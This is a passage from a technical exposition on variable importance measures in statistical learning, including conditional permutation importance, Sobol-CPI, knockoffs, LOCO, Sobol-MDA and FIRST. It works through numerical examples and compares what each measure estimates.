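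This changes the decomposition T_j + M_j + D_j. The first part is still T_j. The second part is the variance of m over the replacement values, and it also becomes T_j, because those values now vary exactly as X_j does once the other inputs are known. The third part vanishes because A and B become the same average. With CPI_j for conditional permutation importance, the increase in loss from a conditional copy,

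CPI_j(m) = 2T_j

In the example of the farmer who fertilises 80% of the irrigated plots and 20% of the dry ones, the true entry and a conditional copy differ with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 on both kinds of plot. The expected squared change in the prediction is 36 × 0.32 = 11.52 on irrigated plots and 4 × 0.32 = 1.28 on dry ones. These average 6.4, which is twice the total index of 3.2, whereas an independent copy gave an average of 10.

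Conditional copies usually lower the score of a dependent input, but they raise it from 0.65 to 0.8 in the example where ordinary shuffling understated the total index.

### What a conditional copy does for a wrong model

The identity requires f = m. For any other fitted model, the importance under squared loss is

CPI_j(f) = 2E[Cov(m(X), f(X) | X_-j)]

This follows from expanding the two squared losses. The model's predictions have the same distribution before and after the replacement, so their mean squares cancel and only the products of m and f remain. Given X_-j, m(X) is independent of the prediction from the conditional copy, so the difference between the products is a covariance.

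Conditional importance is less affected by a model's errors about other inputs. Let Y = X_1 + X_2 + noise, where X_1 and X_2 have variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and let f = X_1 + cX_2. The ordinary permutation importance of X_1 rises from 2 to 2.9 as c falls from 1 to 0.5, but its conditional importance is 0.38 for every c. Predictions at impossible combinations of inputs also no longer affect the result. The three models that agreed on all real cases gave X_1 ordinary importances of 1, 0.75 and 25.75, but its conditional importance is 1 in all three, twice the total index.

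Conditional copies remove the effects of dependence and extrapolation, but they don't correct the model's errors about X_1 itself. For example, if the model's coefficient for X_1 is half the true value, the conditional importance falls from 0.38 to 0.19.

### Shuffling residuals

Someone with a simulator may know the conditional distributions and can draw from them directly. With a data set, the analyst has to estimate them. Reyero Lobo and colleagues analyse a simple method that Chamma and co-authors proposed:

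1. Regress X_j on the other inputs, which gives each case a predicted value of X_j.
2. Subtract the prediction from the actual value to get a residual, and shuffle the residuals among the cases.
3. Add each case's new residual to its own prediction, and measure how much the fitted model's loss rises with this new value of X_j.

In the earlier example with Y = X_1 + X_2 + 0.7X_3 + noise, ordinary shuffling ranked X_3 last even though dropping it did the most harm. The regression predicts X_1 as 0.9X_2, leaving a residual with variance 0.19. Swapping these residuals gives X_1 a score of 0.38, the mean squared change in the output of m. X_3 is independent of the other two inputs, so its score stays at 0.98. Half of each score is the total index. X_3 now ranks first, which is correct for someone choosing an input to drop.

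Small errors in the regression have little effect on the score. Using a slope of 0.8 instead of 0.9 raises the score of X_1 from 0.38 to 0.40. With a slope of zero, the method is the same as ordinary shuffling, and the score is 2.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that the shuffled residuals give valid conditional draws in the limit if the regression converges to the true conditional mean of X_j and if X_j equals that mean plus a remainder independent of the other inputs. Jointly normal inputs meet the second condition.

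Adding shuffled residuals to predicted values doesn't work for many real inputs. Suppose fertiliser is a yes-or-no input, coded as 1 or 0, with a predicted value of 0.8 on irrigated plots and 0.2 on dry ones. The residuals from dry plots are −0.2 and 0.8. Adding them to the prediction for an irrigated plot gives fertiliser values of 0.6 and 1.6, which no plot has. For such an input, it would be better to draw yes or no with the predicted probabilities.

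Shuffling residuals can also fail without any visible sign. Suppose X_1 is ±1 when X_2 = 1 and always 0 when X_2 = 0. The mean of X_1 is zero for both values of X_2, so the residual is X_1 itself. Shuffling the residuals then creates the same impossible combinations as ordinary shuffling.

This method requires one regression per input but no refitting of f. Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue that this regression can often be simple even when the outcome depends on the inputs in a complicated way, for instance if all the inputs come from the same measuring device. The regression also doesn't use Y, so an analyst can train it on cases without recorded outcomes.

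### Sobol-CPI

Averaging the predictions over K draws reduces the score from 2T_j to (1 + 1/K)T_j. Reyero Lobo and colleagues' proposed estimator, Sobol-CPI, uses this to recover the total index. For each test case, it separately adds the residual from each of K cases to the predicted value of X_j, runs the model on the K results, and averages the predictions. It then multiplies the increase in squared loss by K/(K + 1).

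With exact conditional draws of the fertiliser entry, one draw gives 6.4 × 1/2 = 3.2, and ten draws give 3.52 × 10/11 = 3.2. More draws require more predictions but no more regressions. The correction factor applies only to squared loss. For classification error, the method averages the predicted probabilities and then chooses the class, without a correction factor.

Sobol-CPI is particularly good at recognising null inputs, those that add no information about Y once the others are known. Its score for a null input tends to zero if either the conditional draws or the fitted model is right in the limit, a property called double robustness. The covariance formula explains the first case, because m(X) doesn't vary with a null X_j and so has zero conditional covariance with f, however much f wrongly depends on X_j. In the second case, f doesn't depend on X_j, so even very unrealistic replacement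 values don't change its predictions.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues tested whether fitted models learn to ignore null inputs, using 1,000 simulated cases with Y = X_1² + noise and a null input X_2 at correlations of up to 0.9 with X_1. Most standard models gave X_2 an ordinary permutation importance close to zero, but support vector regression and nearest-neighbour regression still depended on it slightly when the correlation was very high. Hooker and Mentch had also seen forests respond to a null input at a correlation of 0.9, so it would be unwise to rely on the model alone to ignore such inputs.

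For inputs that matter, Sobol-CPI is efficient if K grows with the data, meaning that its large-sample variance is as small as any regular estimator can achieve without assuming a particular form for the data. This requires the condition on residuals, an m without abrupt jumps, and errors in both regressions that shrink faster than n^(−1/4). The errors of a correctly specified linear regression shrink much faster than that, and those of flexible methods can often shrink fast enough. With a small fixed K, the estimator loses this efficiency but better separates null inputs from those that matter. An analyst might therefore use K = 1 to decide which inputs to discard and K = 100 to get accurate values.

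Reyero Lobo and colleagues compared these two settings with refitting on a function of 50 correlated inputs, of which only five mattered. They predicted the outcome with an ensemble of forests, boosted trees and other models, but predicted each input with only a simple penalised linear regression. For an important input, Sobol-CPI and refitting gave similar estimates, and for null inputs Sobol-CPI showed no bias. A second version of refitting, which splits the data further, did worse, but it used a single boosted model instead of the ensemble to save computing time, so the comparison was not entirely fair to it.

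### Normal scores

Adding a residual to a prediction can produce a value outside the input's range. For example, if two inputs between 0 and 1 are strongly correlated, a positive residual may push a prediction near 1 above 1. Borgonovo and colleagues avoid this by first replacing each value with its normal score, the value at the same percentile of a standard normal distribution. They run the regression, shuffle the residuals and add them back on this scale, then convert the results to the original scale.

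For example, suppose the normal scores of X_1 and X_2 have a correlation of 0.9, and X_2 is at its 99th percentile. The normal score of X_2 is 2.33, so the predicted score of X_1 is 2.09, and a typical residual is about 0.44 in either direction. The new value of X_1 then lies roughly between its 95th and 99.4th percentiles. The new value can't leave the range of the data, however large the residual is.

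Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new points follow the original distribution if the inputs have a Gaussian copula, meaning that their normal scores are jointly normal. Each input can then have any continuous distribution, but the inputs must depend on each other in the way jointly normal variables do. If X_2 affects only the spread of X_1, normal scores don't help, because the regression still predicts the same value everywhere.

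The method was tried by repeating Hooker and Mentch's ten-input test and averaging the scores over 50 simulated data sets. As the correlation parameter of X_1 and X_2 rises from 0 to 0.9, the published true value of 2T_j for each falls from 0.1667 to 0.0332. At 0.9, both rank below X_7, whose coefficient is only 0.5, and above only the irrelevant X_6.

The published values for the other inputs also change. They should stay the same, because these inputs are independent of the rest and m is additive. For X_3, 2T_j should be 0.1667, but the table lists 0.1756. All the nonzero values for the independent inputs are about 5% too high, which suggests a common scaling error. The published figure for the pair is close to the exact value of 0.0339, calculated for a Gaussian copula with a parameter of 0.9.

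With residuals on the normal scale, the scores from the linear regression and the network nearly matched the true values. The forest's scores moved closer to the true values but varied more. The covariance formula would suggest this, since the forest's predictions were much further from m.

Borgonovo and colleagues also propose two indices based on accumulated local effects, a method that moves each case only to the edges of a narrow interval around its value of X_j. Neither recovers the total index. The first is half the mean squared change in the prediction across an interval, and its values in the ten-input test were far from the true values. For a smooth model, doubling the number of intervals cuts this index to about a quarter, so its size depends mostly on the grid. The second, based on squared slopes, did not reflect the correlation, since the correlated pair scored no differently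 from the three independent inputs with the same coefficient.

### Knockoffs

Knockoffs are artificial inputs, generated without using the outcome, such that swapping any input with its knockoff leaves the joint distribution of all the inputs and knockoffs unchanged. Borgonovo and colleagues generate them on the normal scale, convert them back, and replace X_j with its knockoff. In the ten-input test, the results were again close to the true values for the linear regression and the network, with more variation for the forest.

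They state that this importance also equals 2T_j when f = m, but the definition of a knockoff does not guarantee this. Unlike a conditional copy, a knockoff need not be independent of the original X_j given the other inputs. For example, an exact duplicate of the data meets the definition, and replacing X_j with its duplicate gives an importance of zero. For a linear m and normal inputs, valid knockoffs can give any value from 0 to 4T_j.

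A common way to construct knockoffs makes them as different from the originals as the definition allows. For two normal inputs with a correlation of 0.5, where X_1 has coefficient b, this gives X_1 an importance of 2b², while 2T_1 is 1.5b². At a correlation of 0.9, the two values are 0.4b² and 0.38b². Knockoffs may therefore have done well in the ten-input test partly because the correlation was so high. Residual shuffling doesn't have this mismatch, because the new residual comes from an unrelated case.

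### Refitting without the input

T_j is the loss from removing an input, so an analyst can estimate it by refitting the model without that input. Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) fits one model with all the inputs and another without X_j, then subtracts their losses on test data. This needs no conditional distribution, and neither model is used to predict for unrealistic cases. With p inputs it takes p + 1 fits, which is a lot of computation for a large model.

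The two models also make different errors. Reyero Lobo and colleagues show that, on average, LOCO equals T_j plus the second model's mean squared distance from E[Y | X_-j], minus the first model's mean squared distance from m. The two distances rarely cancel exactly, because the models have different inputs and the analyst fits them separately.

In linear regression with normal inputs, the bias for null inputs shrinks in proportion to 1/n for LOCO and 1/n² for residual shuffling, where n is the number of training cases. With ten inputs, 200 training cases and a noise variance of 1, the average LOCO score of a null input is about −0.0055. The score is negative because the regression without that input has one fewer coefficient to estimate. For the same input, half the conditional permutation importance averages about 0.00025 if the analyst trains the two regressions it needs on separate samples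 of 200.

Hooker and Mentch's variant shuffles the column and then retrains the model on the shuffled data. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* points out that this variant also estimates T_j. The shuffled column carries no information, so the new model can do no better than predict from the other inputs. The new model has as many coefficients as the original, which removes the average bias for a null input in the linear example.

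Molnar's 2025 textbook argues that LOCO and conditional permutation are not directly comparable, because LOCO describes a learning algorithm while conditional permutation describes a single model. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* replies that both estimate the same property of the population, up to the factor of two. This is true when the models are accurate. When they are poor, Molnar's distinction matters, because conditional permutation gives twice the average covariance between m and the particular f being evaluated, while refitting gives a different quantity.

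### Projecting a forest's trees

A random forest allows a substitute for refitting that takes less computation, because its trees already divide the training cases into groups. Bénard and colleagues developed Sobol-MDA, which makes each tree ignore its splits on X_j. When a case reaches such a split, it goes down both branches and ends up in several leaves. The tree then predicts the average outcome of the training cases that reach the same set of leaves. This projects the tree's cells onto the space of the other inputs. The score is the increase in squared error on left-out cases, divided by the variance of Y, so it estimates the total index share.

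Suppose a tree splits the dependent harvest data first on fertiliser and then on irrigation. Without its fertiliser record, an irrigated plot follows both branches of the first split and reaches two leaves, which predict 12 tonnes with fertiliser and 6 without. All the irrigated training plots reach these same two leaves, and 80% of them had fertiliser, so the weighted average of the two predictions is 10.8 tonnes, which is A, the best forecast without the fertiliser record.

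An earlier algorithm, which Lundberg and co-authors designed for SHAP, also sends cases down both branches, but it weights each branch by its share of the training cases. Half of all plots get fertiliser, so it would predict 9, which is B. When inputs are dependent, this algorithm restores D_j, the part that the projection removes.

Bénard and colleagues tested both on their example in which the sign of X_3 determines which of two products applies. They used 3,000 cases, 300 trees and ten repetitions. The table gives the mean estimates of the total index share, with standard deviations in brackets.

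| Input | True share | Refitting | Sobol-MDA | Lundberg's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X_3 | 0.47 | 0.42 (0.06) | 0.45 (0.03) | 0.43 (0.03) |
| X_4 and X_5, each | 0.10 | 0.06 (0.04) | 0.08 (0.01) | 0.13 (0.01) |
| X_1 and X_2, each | 0.07 | 0.03 (0.04) | 0.05 (0.01) | 0.22–0.23 (0.01–0.02) |

Sobol-MDA and refitting both rank the inputs correctly on average, but the refitted scores vary so much that a single run could easily reverse the order of X_1 and X_4. The refitted scores come from the estimator of Williamson and colleagues, which splits the data several times. Bénard and colleagues attribute the variation to this splitting, so a simpler form of refitting could do better than the one in the table.

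A second simulation used 1,000 cases and 200 inputs in five groups of 40, with a correlation of 0.8 within each group. Only one input per group was relevant. Sobol-MDA ranked the five relevant inputs as the top five 90% of the time. The Ishwaran-Kogalur permutation score did so 33% of the time, and the Breiman-Cutler score and refitting never did.

The values were less accurate than the ranking. The formula for T_j in a linear model gives a true share of 0.092 for the strongest input and 0.023 for each of the other four. Bénard and colleagues report Sobol-MDA scores of 0.035 for the strongest input and between 0.002 and 0.005 for the other four. With so many inputs and so few cases, the forest was probably still far from m. These scores were good enough for choosing inputs, but they would badly mislead someone who wanted to know how much accuracy each input adds.

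On two real data sets, one on HIV and one on ozone, Bénard and colleagues repeatedly discarded the input with the lowest score and refitted the forest. They measured the error by tenfold cross-validation, repeated 40 times. Discarding by Sobol-MDA led to more accurate forests than discarding by the permutation scores or by refitting.

Sobol-MDA saves more computing time as the number of inputs grows. By their analysis, doubling that number quadruples the time needed to refit for every input but doesn't change the time Sobol-MDA takes.

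They also prove that Sobol-MDA converges to the total index share. The proof needs slightly modified forests, continuous inputs that fill a box, and very small trees. Two to the power of the number of leaves has to grow more slowly than the number of cases per tree, which suggests fewer than 20 leaves even for a million cases. Ordinary forests grow much larger trees, so the theorem doesn't cover them, and the evidence for them comes from the simulations.

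### Comparing neighbours

Huang and Joseph estimate the total index without fitting a model. For each case, they find the nearest neighbour on all the inputs except X_j and take half the squared difference between the two outcomes. This is Jansen's formula with the neighbour's value as the conditional copy. The average estimates T_j plus the noise variance, so they estimate the noise variance from neighbours that match on every input and subtract it. In the dependent harvest example, the average is 4.2 for pairs of plots that match on irrigation and 1 for pairs that match on both treatments, so the estimate of T_j is 3.2.

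The method uses only real cases, so it can't create an impossible one. But when there are many inputs, a case's nearest neighbour can be far away. With 1,000 cases spread evenly over nine inputs that each range from 0 to 1, the distance is typically more than 0.4. The two cases' outcomes then differ partly because their other inputs differ. Irrelevant inputs worsen this problem because they make it harder to find a close match on the relevant ones.

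Their full procedure, FIRST, therefore begins by selecting inputs, adding them one at a time for as long as the estimated explained variance increases. It then removes any input whose estimated total index is zero, recalculates the rest, and repeats until all remaining indices are positive. The final scores are total indices relative to the selected inputs, so they can differ from T_j computed with every column in the data set.

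FIRST performed well in simulations with 1,000 cases and many irrelevant inputs. One test used the Friedman function, which depends on five inputs. With up to 1,000 inputs and a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring ones, FIRST selected exactly the right five in every run. At a correlation of 0.9, it did so in 58% to 67% of runs, depending on the number of inputs, and the running time rose from 5 seconds for 50 inputs to about six minutes for 1,000.

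Huang and Joseph also compared FIRST with refitting, using data on 4,177 abalones to predict each shellfish's age from its sex and seven measurements. FIRST discarded height, and a random forest on the other seven inputs had a mean squared error of 4.59, compared with 4.61 for all eight. No other subset had a lower error. The two methods agreed on the three most important inputs, with the weight of the meat first. They disagreed only about sex and diameter. FIRST ranked diameter fourth and sex sixth, but dropping sex raised the forest's error by 0.098, compared with only 0.020 for diameter.

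### Choosing what to estimate

Correcting the extrapolation takes at least one more model, which is why Hooker, Mentch and Zhou ended the title of their 2021 article with "there is no free variable importance". FIRST avoids the extra model and Sobol-MDA reuses an existing one, but both methods still have to estimate something besides f.

| Method | What the analyst must estimate | Extra work for each input | When it can fail |
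|---|---|---|---|
| Residual shuffling and Sobol-CPI | The mean of X_j given the other inputs | One simple regression | The spread or shape of X_j depends on the other inputs |
| Residuals of normal scores | The same mean, on the normal scale | One regression | The inputs don't have a Gaussian copula |
| LOCO | A second predictor, without X_j | One full model | The errors of the two models don't cancel |
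| Sobol-MDA | A second predictor, from the existing trees | New predictions only | The forest is far from m |
| FIRST | Close neighbours | A neighbour search | The nearest cases are far apart |

For a few hundred correlated, roughly normal measurements and a model that takes a lot of computing, fitting a regression for each input is probably the easiest method to get right. Refitting the model is better for yes-or-no inputs, or inputs whose spread changes from case to case, if the analyst has enough computing time. For a random forest with too many inputs to refit without each one, Sobol-MDA is the natural choice for ranking the inputs, though its values should be interpreted more cautiously than the ranking.

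These methods fail for different reasons, so an analyst can use one to check another. For an accurate model, half the conditional permutation importance should match the LOCO score within sampling error. If the halved importance is much larger, a likely cause is that the shuffled residuals still produce unrealistic cases, which are often visible in a plot of the new values against the other inputs.

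## Which measure answers which question

Suppose a model predicts house prices from floor area, number of rooms and neighbourhood. Bigger houses tend to have more rooms, so the first two inputs carry overlapping information, while neighbourhood adds information that neither provides. A regulator may ask whether the predicted price depends on the number of rooms at all. A firm that pays surveyors to count rooms wants to know how much accuracy it would lose without the count. An economist explaining prices to a city council needs a ranking of all three inputs. No single importance score serves all these people, and much of the disagreement in the literature arises because researchers have different users in mind.

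### What a score of zero means

*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann et al., 2024) distinguishes two ways an input can be related to the outcome Y. An input has an unconditional association with Y if it carries information about Y by itself, and a conditional association if it carries information about Y when all the other inputs are already known. A doctor who wants to know which blood tests are linked to a disease is asking about unconditional association, while one who wants to know whether the clinic could drop a particular test without losing accuracy is asking about conditional association.

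Ewald and colleagues link permutation importance to unconditional association and conclude that it is unsuitable for detecting conditional association. In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion argue nearly the opposite, that for m, permutation importance is zero exactly when X_j adds no information about Y given the other inputs.

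Ewald and colleagues prove that a nonzero importance implies an unconditional association between X_j and Y if X_j is independent of the other inputs given Y. To conclude from zero importance that there is no association, they also assume that X_j is independent of the other inputs overall and that the model is the best predictor under log loss.

Independence given Y is plausible when Y is a disease and the inputs are symptoms it causes separately. It rarely holds when the inputs jointly produce the outcome. If an unfertilised plot has a large harvest, for example, it was probably irrigated, so fertiliser and irrigation are dependent given the harvest. For a yes-or-no outcome, X_j can be independent of the other inputs both unconditionally and given Y only if X_j, or the whole set of other inputs, is independent of Y.

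Reyero Lobo and colleagues also point out that these conditions blur the distinction they are meant to test. An input that is independent of Y, and independent of the other inputs given Y, is jointly independent of Y and the other inputs, so it has no association of either kind.

Their own result assumes that Y = m(X) + noise, with noise independent of the inputs, or that Y is binary and its probability is a one-to-one function of m. The loss must be strictly convex, and no input may be an exact function of the others. Under squared loss, the main step follows from PI_j(m) ≥ T_j. If the importance is zero, the total index is also zero, so m doesn't vary with X_j once the other inputs are known. Since the noise is independent of the inputs, Y doesn't depend on X_j either, given the other inputs.

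Three examples show where the two interpretations differ:

- **Exclusive or.** X_1 and X_2 are independent fair coin flips, coded 0 or 1, and Y is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The input of interest is X_1.
- **Noisy proxy.** Y equals X_1, and X_2 is X_1 plus a small measurement error. The input of interest is X_2.
- **Spread only.** Y is X_2 plus noise with a standard deviation of 1 when X_1 = 0 and 3 when X_1 = 1. X_1 is a fair coin flip, independent of X_2, and is the input of interest.

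| Example | Informative alone? | Informative given the other input? | PI for m | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive or | No | Yes | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Noisy proxy | Yes | No | 0 | 0 |
| Spread only | Yes | Yes | 0 | 0 |

With exclusive or, knowing X_1 alone leaves the probability that Y = 1 at one half. Its permutation importance is still 0.5, because a shuffled X_1 is wrong half of the time and each wrong value turns a correct prediction into an error of 1. Ewald and colleagues use the same example to show that independent inputs are not enough for their interpretation, so the two groups agree on the calculation. The proxy predicts Y well by itself but has no importance, because m ignores it. In both cases, permutation importance follows the conditional association, as Reyero Lobo and colleagues say.

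Both interpretations fail in the spread-only example, which resembles one by Ewald and colleagues. Squared loss depends on the model only through its prediction of the average, and X_1 doesn't affect the average. If a model predicted a full normal distribution and the analyst scored it by log loss, the importance of X_1 would be 0.89. Reyero Lobo and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the noise is independent of the inputs. They consider this reasonable because most fitted models capture only averages, but a farmer who worries about a ruinous year might also need to know which inputs affect the spread.

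### A zero for m and a score for f

The result for m doesn't necessarily hold for a fitted model. Ewald and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is pure noise, the two inputs are identical, and the model is f = X_1 − X_2. The model predicts zero on real cases, which is the best possible prediction, but shuffling X_1 raises its loss by 2.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues rule out identical inputs, but weaker dependence can cause the same problem. Let X_2 be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let Y be X_2 plus noise. X_1 is 0 or 1 when X_2 = 0, and 1 or 2 when X_2 = 1, again with equal probability. Neither input determines the other, and X_1 gives no further information about Y once X_2 is known. But a tree that splits on X_1 first could predict 0 when X_1 = 0 and 1 when X_1 = 2, and use X_2 only when X_1 = 1. The tree would equal m at every combination that can occur, but shuffling X_1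 creates impossible combinations, so the importance of X_1 would be 0.25. The result therefore also requires either a version of m that ignores X_1 at impossible combinations or a population in which shuffling creates none.

Near-duplicates cause problems in practice too. In a simulation by Ewald and colleagues, X_1 and X_2 differed by an error with a standard deviation of only 0.001, and neither had any relation to Y. A linear model with pairwise interactions, fitted to 7,000 cases, had an R² of 0.997 on test data. It contained the term 0.36X_1 − 0.36X_2, which is almost zero on real cases. Shuffling X_1 breaks the cancellation, and this term alone would then raise the loss by about 0.26, or 25 times the model's ordinary loss of 0.01. The coefficient's standard error is about 1.2, so a value of 0.36 is well within sampling error. Reducing the average false importance to 0.01 would take about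 two million training cases.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues saw no such false importance in their simulation, which used ten normal inputs, 5,000 cases and gradient boosting, a method that adds many small trees together. An input that did not affect the outcome got a permutation importance of about zero. But the correlation between neighbouring inputs was only 0.6. A fitted model can learn to ignore a moderately correlated null input long before it can separate two near-duplicates, so the two simulations are compatible.

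The groups also disagree about data on daily bicycle rentals. Ewald and colleagues found that shuffling and refitting ranked the inputs differently, and warned that inputs with high permutation scores might not be associated with rentals at all. Reyero Lobo and colleagues reply that in their own analysis, shuffling gave no importance to the year, which they argue adds no predictive power. That result supports their theory, but a correct score of zero for one input doesn't rule out false positives.

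A simpler way to measure unconditional association, suggested by Ewald and colleagues, is to fit a model to X_j alone and compare its loss with that of a constant prediction. Under squared loss, the best such model reduces the loss by the first-order index, which is positive for the proxy and zero for exclusive or.

### Testing whether an input matters

Estimated importances are rarely exactly zero, so analysts want a significance test. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* cites work by Chamma and co-authors showing that the obvious test, a t-test on each row's change in loss, gives too many false positives when inputs are highly correlated. Its authors know of no fully valid test for ordinary permutation importance.

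Suppose we fit a linear regression f to Y = X_1 + noise, including a null input X_2 that is correlated with X_1. The fitted coefficient of X_2 is some small nonzero number c. Because the inputs are correlated, the coefficient of X_1 tends to err in the direction that compensates, and the two errors partly cancel on unshuffled data. Shuffling X_2 removes this compensation, so the loss of f increases on average by an amount proportional to c². The t-test can detect this increase, even though shuffling X_2 doesn't change the loss of m.

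For an input that matters, the problem would disappear in large samples, because the false increase shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the standard error only in proportion to 1/√n. But for a null input, each row's change in loss is roughly proportional to c, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The standard error then shrinks as fast as the false increase, so the increase never becomes negligible relative to it. Statisticians say that the influence function vanishes, meaning that the independent contributions from each row, which usually make the estimate approximately normal, are zero for m.

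In this example, with large training and test sets of equal size, a one-sided t-test at the 5% level would classify X_2 as important about 8% of the time at a correlation of 0.5, 33% at 0.9, and 73% at 0.99. Enlarging both sets would not lower these rates.

Tests of the total index must also deal with a vanishing influence function. Verdinelli and Wasserman describe three remedies, all of which they call ad hoc. Williamson and co-authors estimate two parts of the index on separate data, Dai and co-authors add random noise to the estimate, and Verdinelli and Wasserman widen the confidence interval by the standard deviation of Y divided by √n. Each remedy makes the interval wider than it should be for a null input, so weak effects are harder to detect. Verdinelli and Wasserman's remedy also depends on the units of Y, because the index is in squared units of Y while the added width is in units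 of Y.

Conditional copies allow a cleaner test of whether X_j adds anything given the other inputs. If it adds nothing, its real column is statistically indistinguishable from a column of conditional copies. An analyst can generate 99 such columns, compute a fixed model's loss on test data with each of them, and rank the loss from the real column among the results. For a null input, the real column has a 1% chance of giving the lowest loss. Reyero Lobo and colleagues mention a test of this kind by Tansey and co-authors that controls false positives in samples of any size, provided the conditional distribution is correct. Ordinary shuffled columns would not work, because their relation to the other inputs distinguishes them from the real column.

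### Should overlap lower a score?

People who agree that an input matters may still disagree about how much. Suppose the three house inputs follow the earlier example, Y = X_1 + X_2 + 0.7X_3 + noise. Floor area (X_1) and number of rooms (X_2) have a correlation of 0.9, and X_3 is the neighbourhood.

| Input | Loss from removing it, T | Half its permutation importance | Shapley effect | Gain from using it alone |
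|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 0.19 | 1.00 | 1.90 | 3.61 |
| Rooms | 0.19 | 1.00 | 1.90 | 3.61 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 |

All four measures agree about the neighbourhood. For floor area, they differ by a factor of up to 19.

Verdinelli and Wasserman object that a reader could take the 0.19 to mean that the price hardly depends on floor area. They call this correlation distortion, having called it correlation bias in their earlier article. They propose three axioms for a better measure:

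1. **Functional dependence.** The importance of X_j is zero if and only if m is not a function of x_j.
2. **Freedom from correlation.** The importance may depend on how Y behaves given the inputs, on the distribution of X_j, and on the joint distribution of the other inputs. It may not depend on how X_j is related to those other inputs.
3. **Agreement with linear models.** If m is linear, the importance of X_j is its squared coefficient.

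They admit the third axiom is debatable and say that dropping it would not change their main conclusions. They also want a measure that is easy to compute, has little bias when the estimate of m is slightly wrong, and doesn't depend on regions with little data.

The total index violates the second axiom. Permutation importance, divided by 2Var(X_j), satisfies it for additive functions but not in general, since interactions can make the score rise with the correlation. Decorrelated LOCO, which treats X_j as independent of the other inputs, satisfies all three axioms after division by Var(X_j). But it needs predictions where there may be no data, and it is sensitive to errors in m. Verdinelli and Wasserman call the correction for correlation a "Faustian bargain" and end up recommending a compromise, normalised LOCO:

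T_j / E[(X_j − E[X_j | X_-j])²]

The denominator is the variance in X_j that the other inputs can't predict. For floor area this gives 0.19/0.19 = 1, its squared coefficient. Normalised LOCO doesn't require predictions for unrealistic cases. In the earlier example with the switch, it gives X_1 0.21/0.19, or about 1.13, the same as decorrelated LOCO. But normalised LOCO doesn't always remove the effect of dependence. In the example where shuffling understated the total index, it is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, while decorrelated LOCO divided by Var(X_1) is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5.

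*Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) reports simulations in which LOCO, normalised LOCO and Shapley values "underestimate" the importance of correlated inputs. It proposes converting the inputs into independent ones and computing total indices for those. Reyero Lobo and colleagues object that this method can give importance to an irrelevant input that is correlated with a relevant one.

### Choosing inputs and explaining them

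For a firm that wants to save on surveys, 0.19 is the right number for floor area. Bénard and colleagues distinguish two common aims: finding a small set of inputs that predicts accurately, and finding and ranking all influential inputs so that experts can study them. If two influential inputs are strongly correlated, an analyst with the first aim would discard one of them. An analyst with the second aim would keep both, because they may be distinct physical quantities that mean different things to an expert.

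The choice of measure seems to depend more on what the score is for than on a statistical disagreement. Bénard and colleagues recommend the total index for choosing a small set of inputs. Reyero Lobo and colleagues use the house example to argue that overlap between inputs should lower a score meant to measure an input's unique contribution. Neither group says overlap should lower the score for every purpose. Bladen and colleagues, who derived formulas for both shuffling and removal, decline to prefer either.

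Using total indices to choose several inputs to drop together can mislead when the inputs are perfect duplicates. In Cho and Joseph's example of Y = X_1 + X_2 with perfectly correlated inputs, both total indices are zero. An analyst can drop either input without raising the loss, but dropping both would raise it by 4 if each input has a variance of 1.

Verdinelli and Wasserman would say that the importance of X_1 can't be estimated here, because the data contain no information about what happens when one input changes without the other. This seems a better answer than zero for someone who wants to explain Y, though zero is better for someone deciding whether to drop a single column. Reyero Lobo and colleagues avoid the case by advising analysts to filter out repeated inputs first.

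For inputs that overlap without being identical, Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest starting with one input, repeatedly adding the input most correlated with the group, and computing the removal loss for the group at each step. For house prices, removing floor area alone increases the loss by 0.19, but removing floor area and rooms together increases it by 3.8. Given both numbers, a reader is unlikely to conclude that size doesn't matter.

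Shapley effects divide the shared contribution among the inputs instead. An input's Shapley effect is the explained variance it adds, averaged over every order in which the inputs could enter. Floor area adds 3.61 if it enters before rooms and 0.19 if it enters after, so its Shapley effect is 1.9. The effects of all the inputs add up to the variance of m. The drawback is that a proxy also gets a share. If m = X_1 and X_2 has a correlation of 0.9 with X_1, Cho and Joseph's formula gives X_2 about 40% of the variance, although m does not depend on X_2.

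### Shuffling as an experiment

Drawing an input independently of everything else resembles a randomised experiment, but it changes only the model's inputs. A farmer who wants to know what fertiliser does could flip a coin to decide whether to fertilise each plot, which would break any link between fertiliser and irrigation. Shuffling the fertiliser column in the data breaks the same link, but nobody treats any plot differently or observes a new harvest. Fisher and colleagues describe shuffling as an intervention whose effect is on the model's performance.

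They also show when the result says something about the world. Let X_j be a treatment that each case either gets (1) or doesn't (0), and let Δ be the average effect of the treatment among cases with the same values of the other inputs. They assume that, given those other inputs, treatment is independent of how each case would turn out with and without it. They also assume that every kind of case has some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated. Their result, rewritten for the difference in squared loss, is then

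PI_j(m) = Var(X_j) × (E[Δ² | X_j = 1] + E[Δ² | X_j = 0])

Suppose the harvest example meets these assumptions. Fertiliser adds 2 tonnes on dry plots and 6 on irrigated ones. If the farmer fertilises 80% of irrigated plots and 20% of dry ones, the mean squared effect is 29.6 on fertilised plots and 10.4 on unfertilised ones. Var(X_j) is 0.25, so the importance is 0.25 × (29.6 + 10.4) = 10, as before.

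Squaring the effects keeps benefits and harms from cancelling. In the exclusive-or example, switching X_1 from 0 to 1 raises Y by 1 when X_2 = 0 and lowers it by 1 when X_2 = 1. The average effect is zero, but the importance is 0.5. For the same reason, a treatment that helps half of patients and harms the other half could have high importance, so the score doesn't show whether the treatment is worth giving.

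The total index has a similar formula under the same assumptions:

T_j = E[Var(X_j | X_-j) × Δ²]

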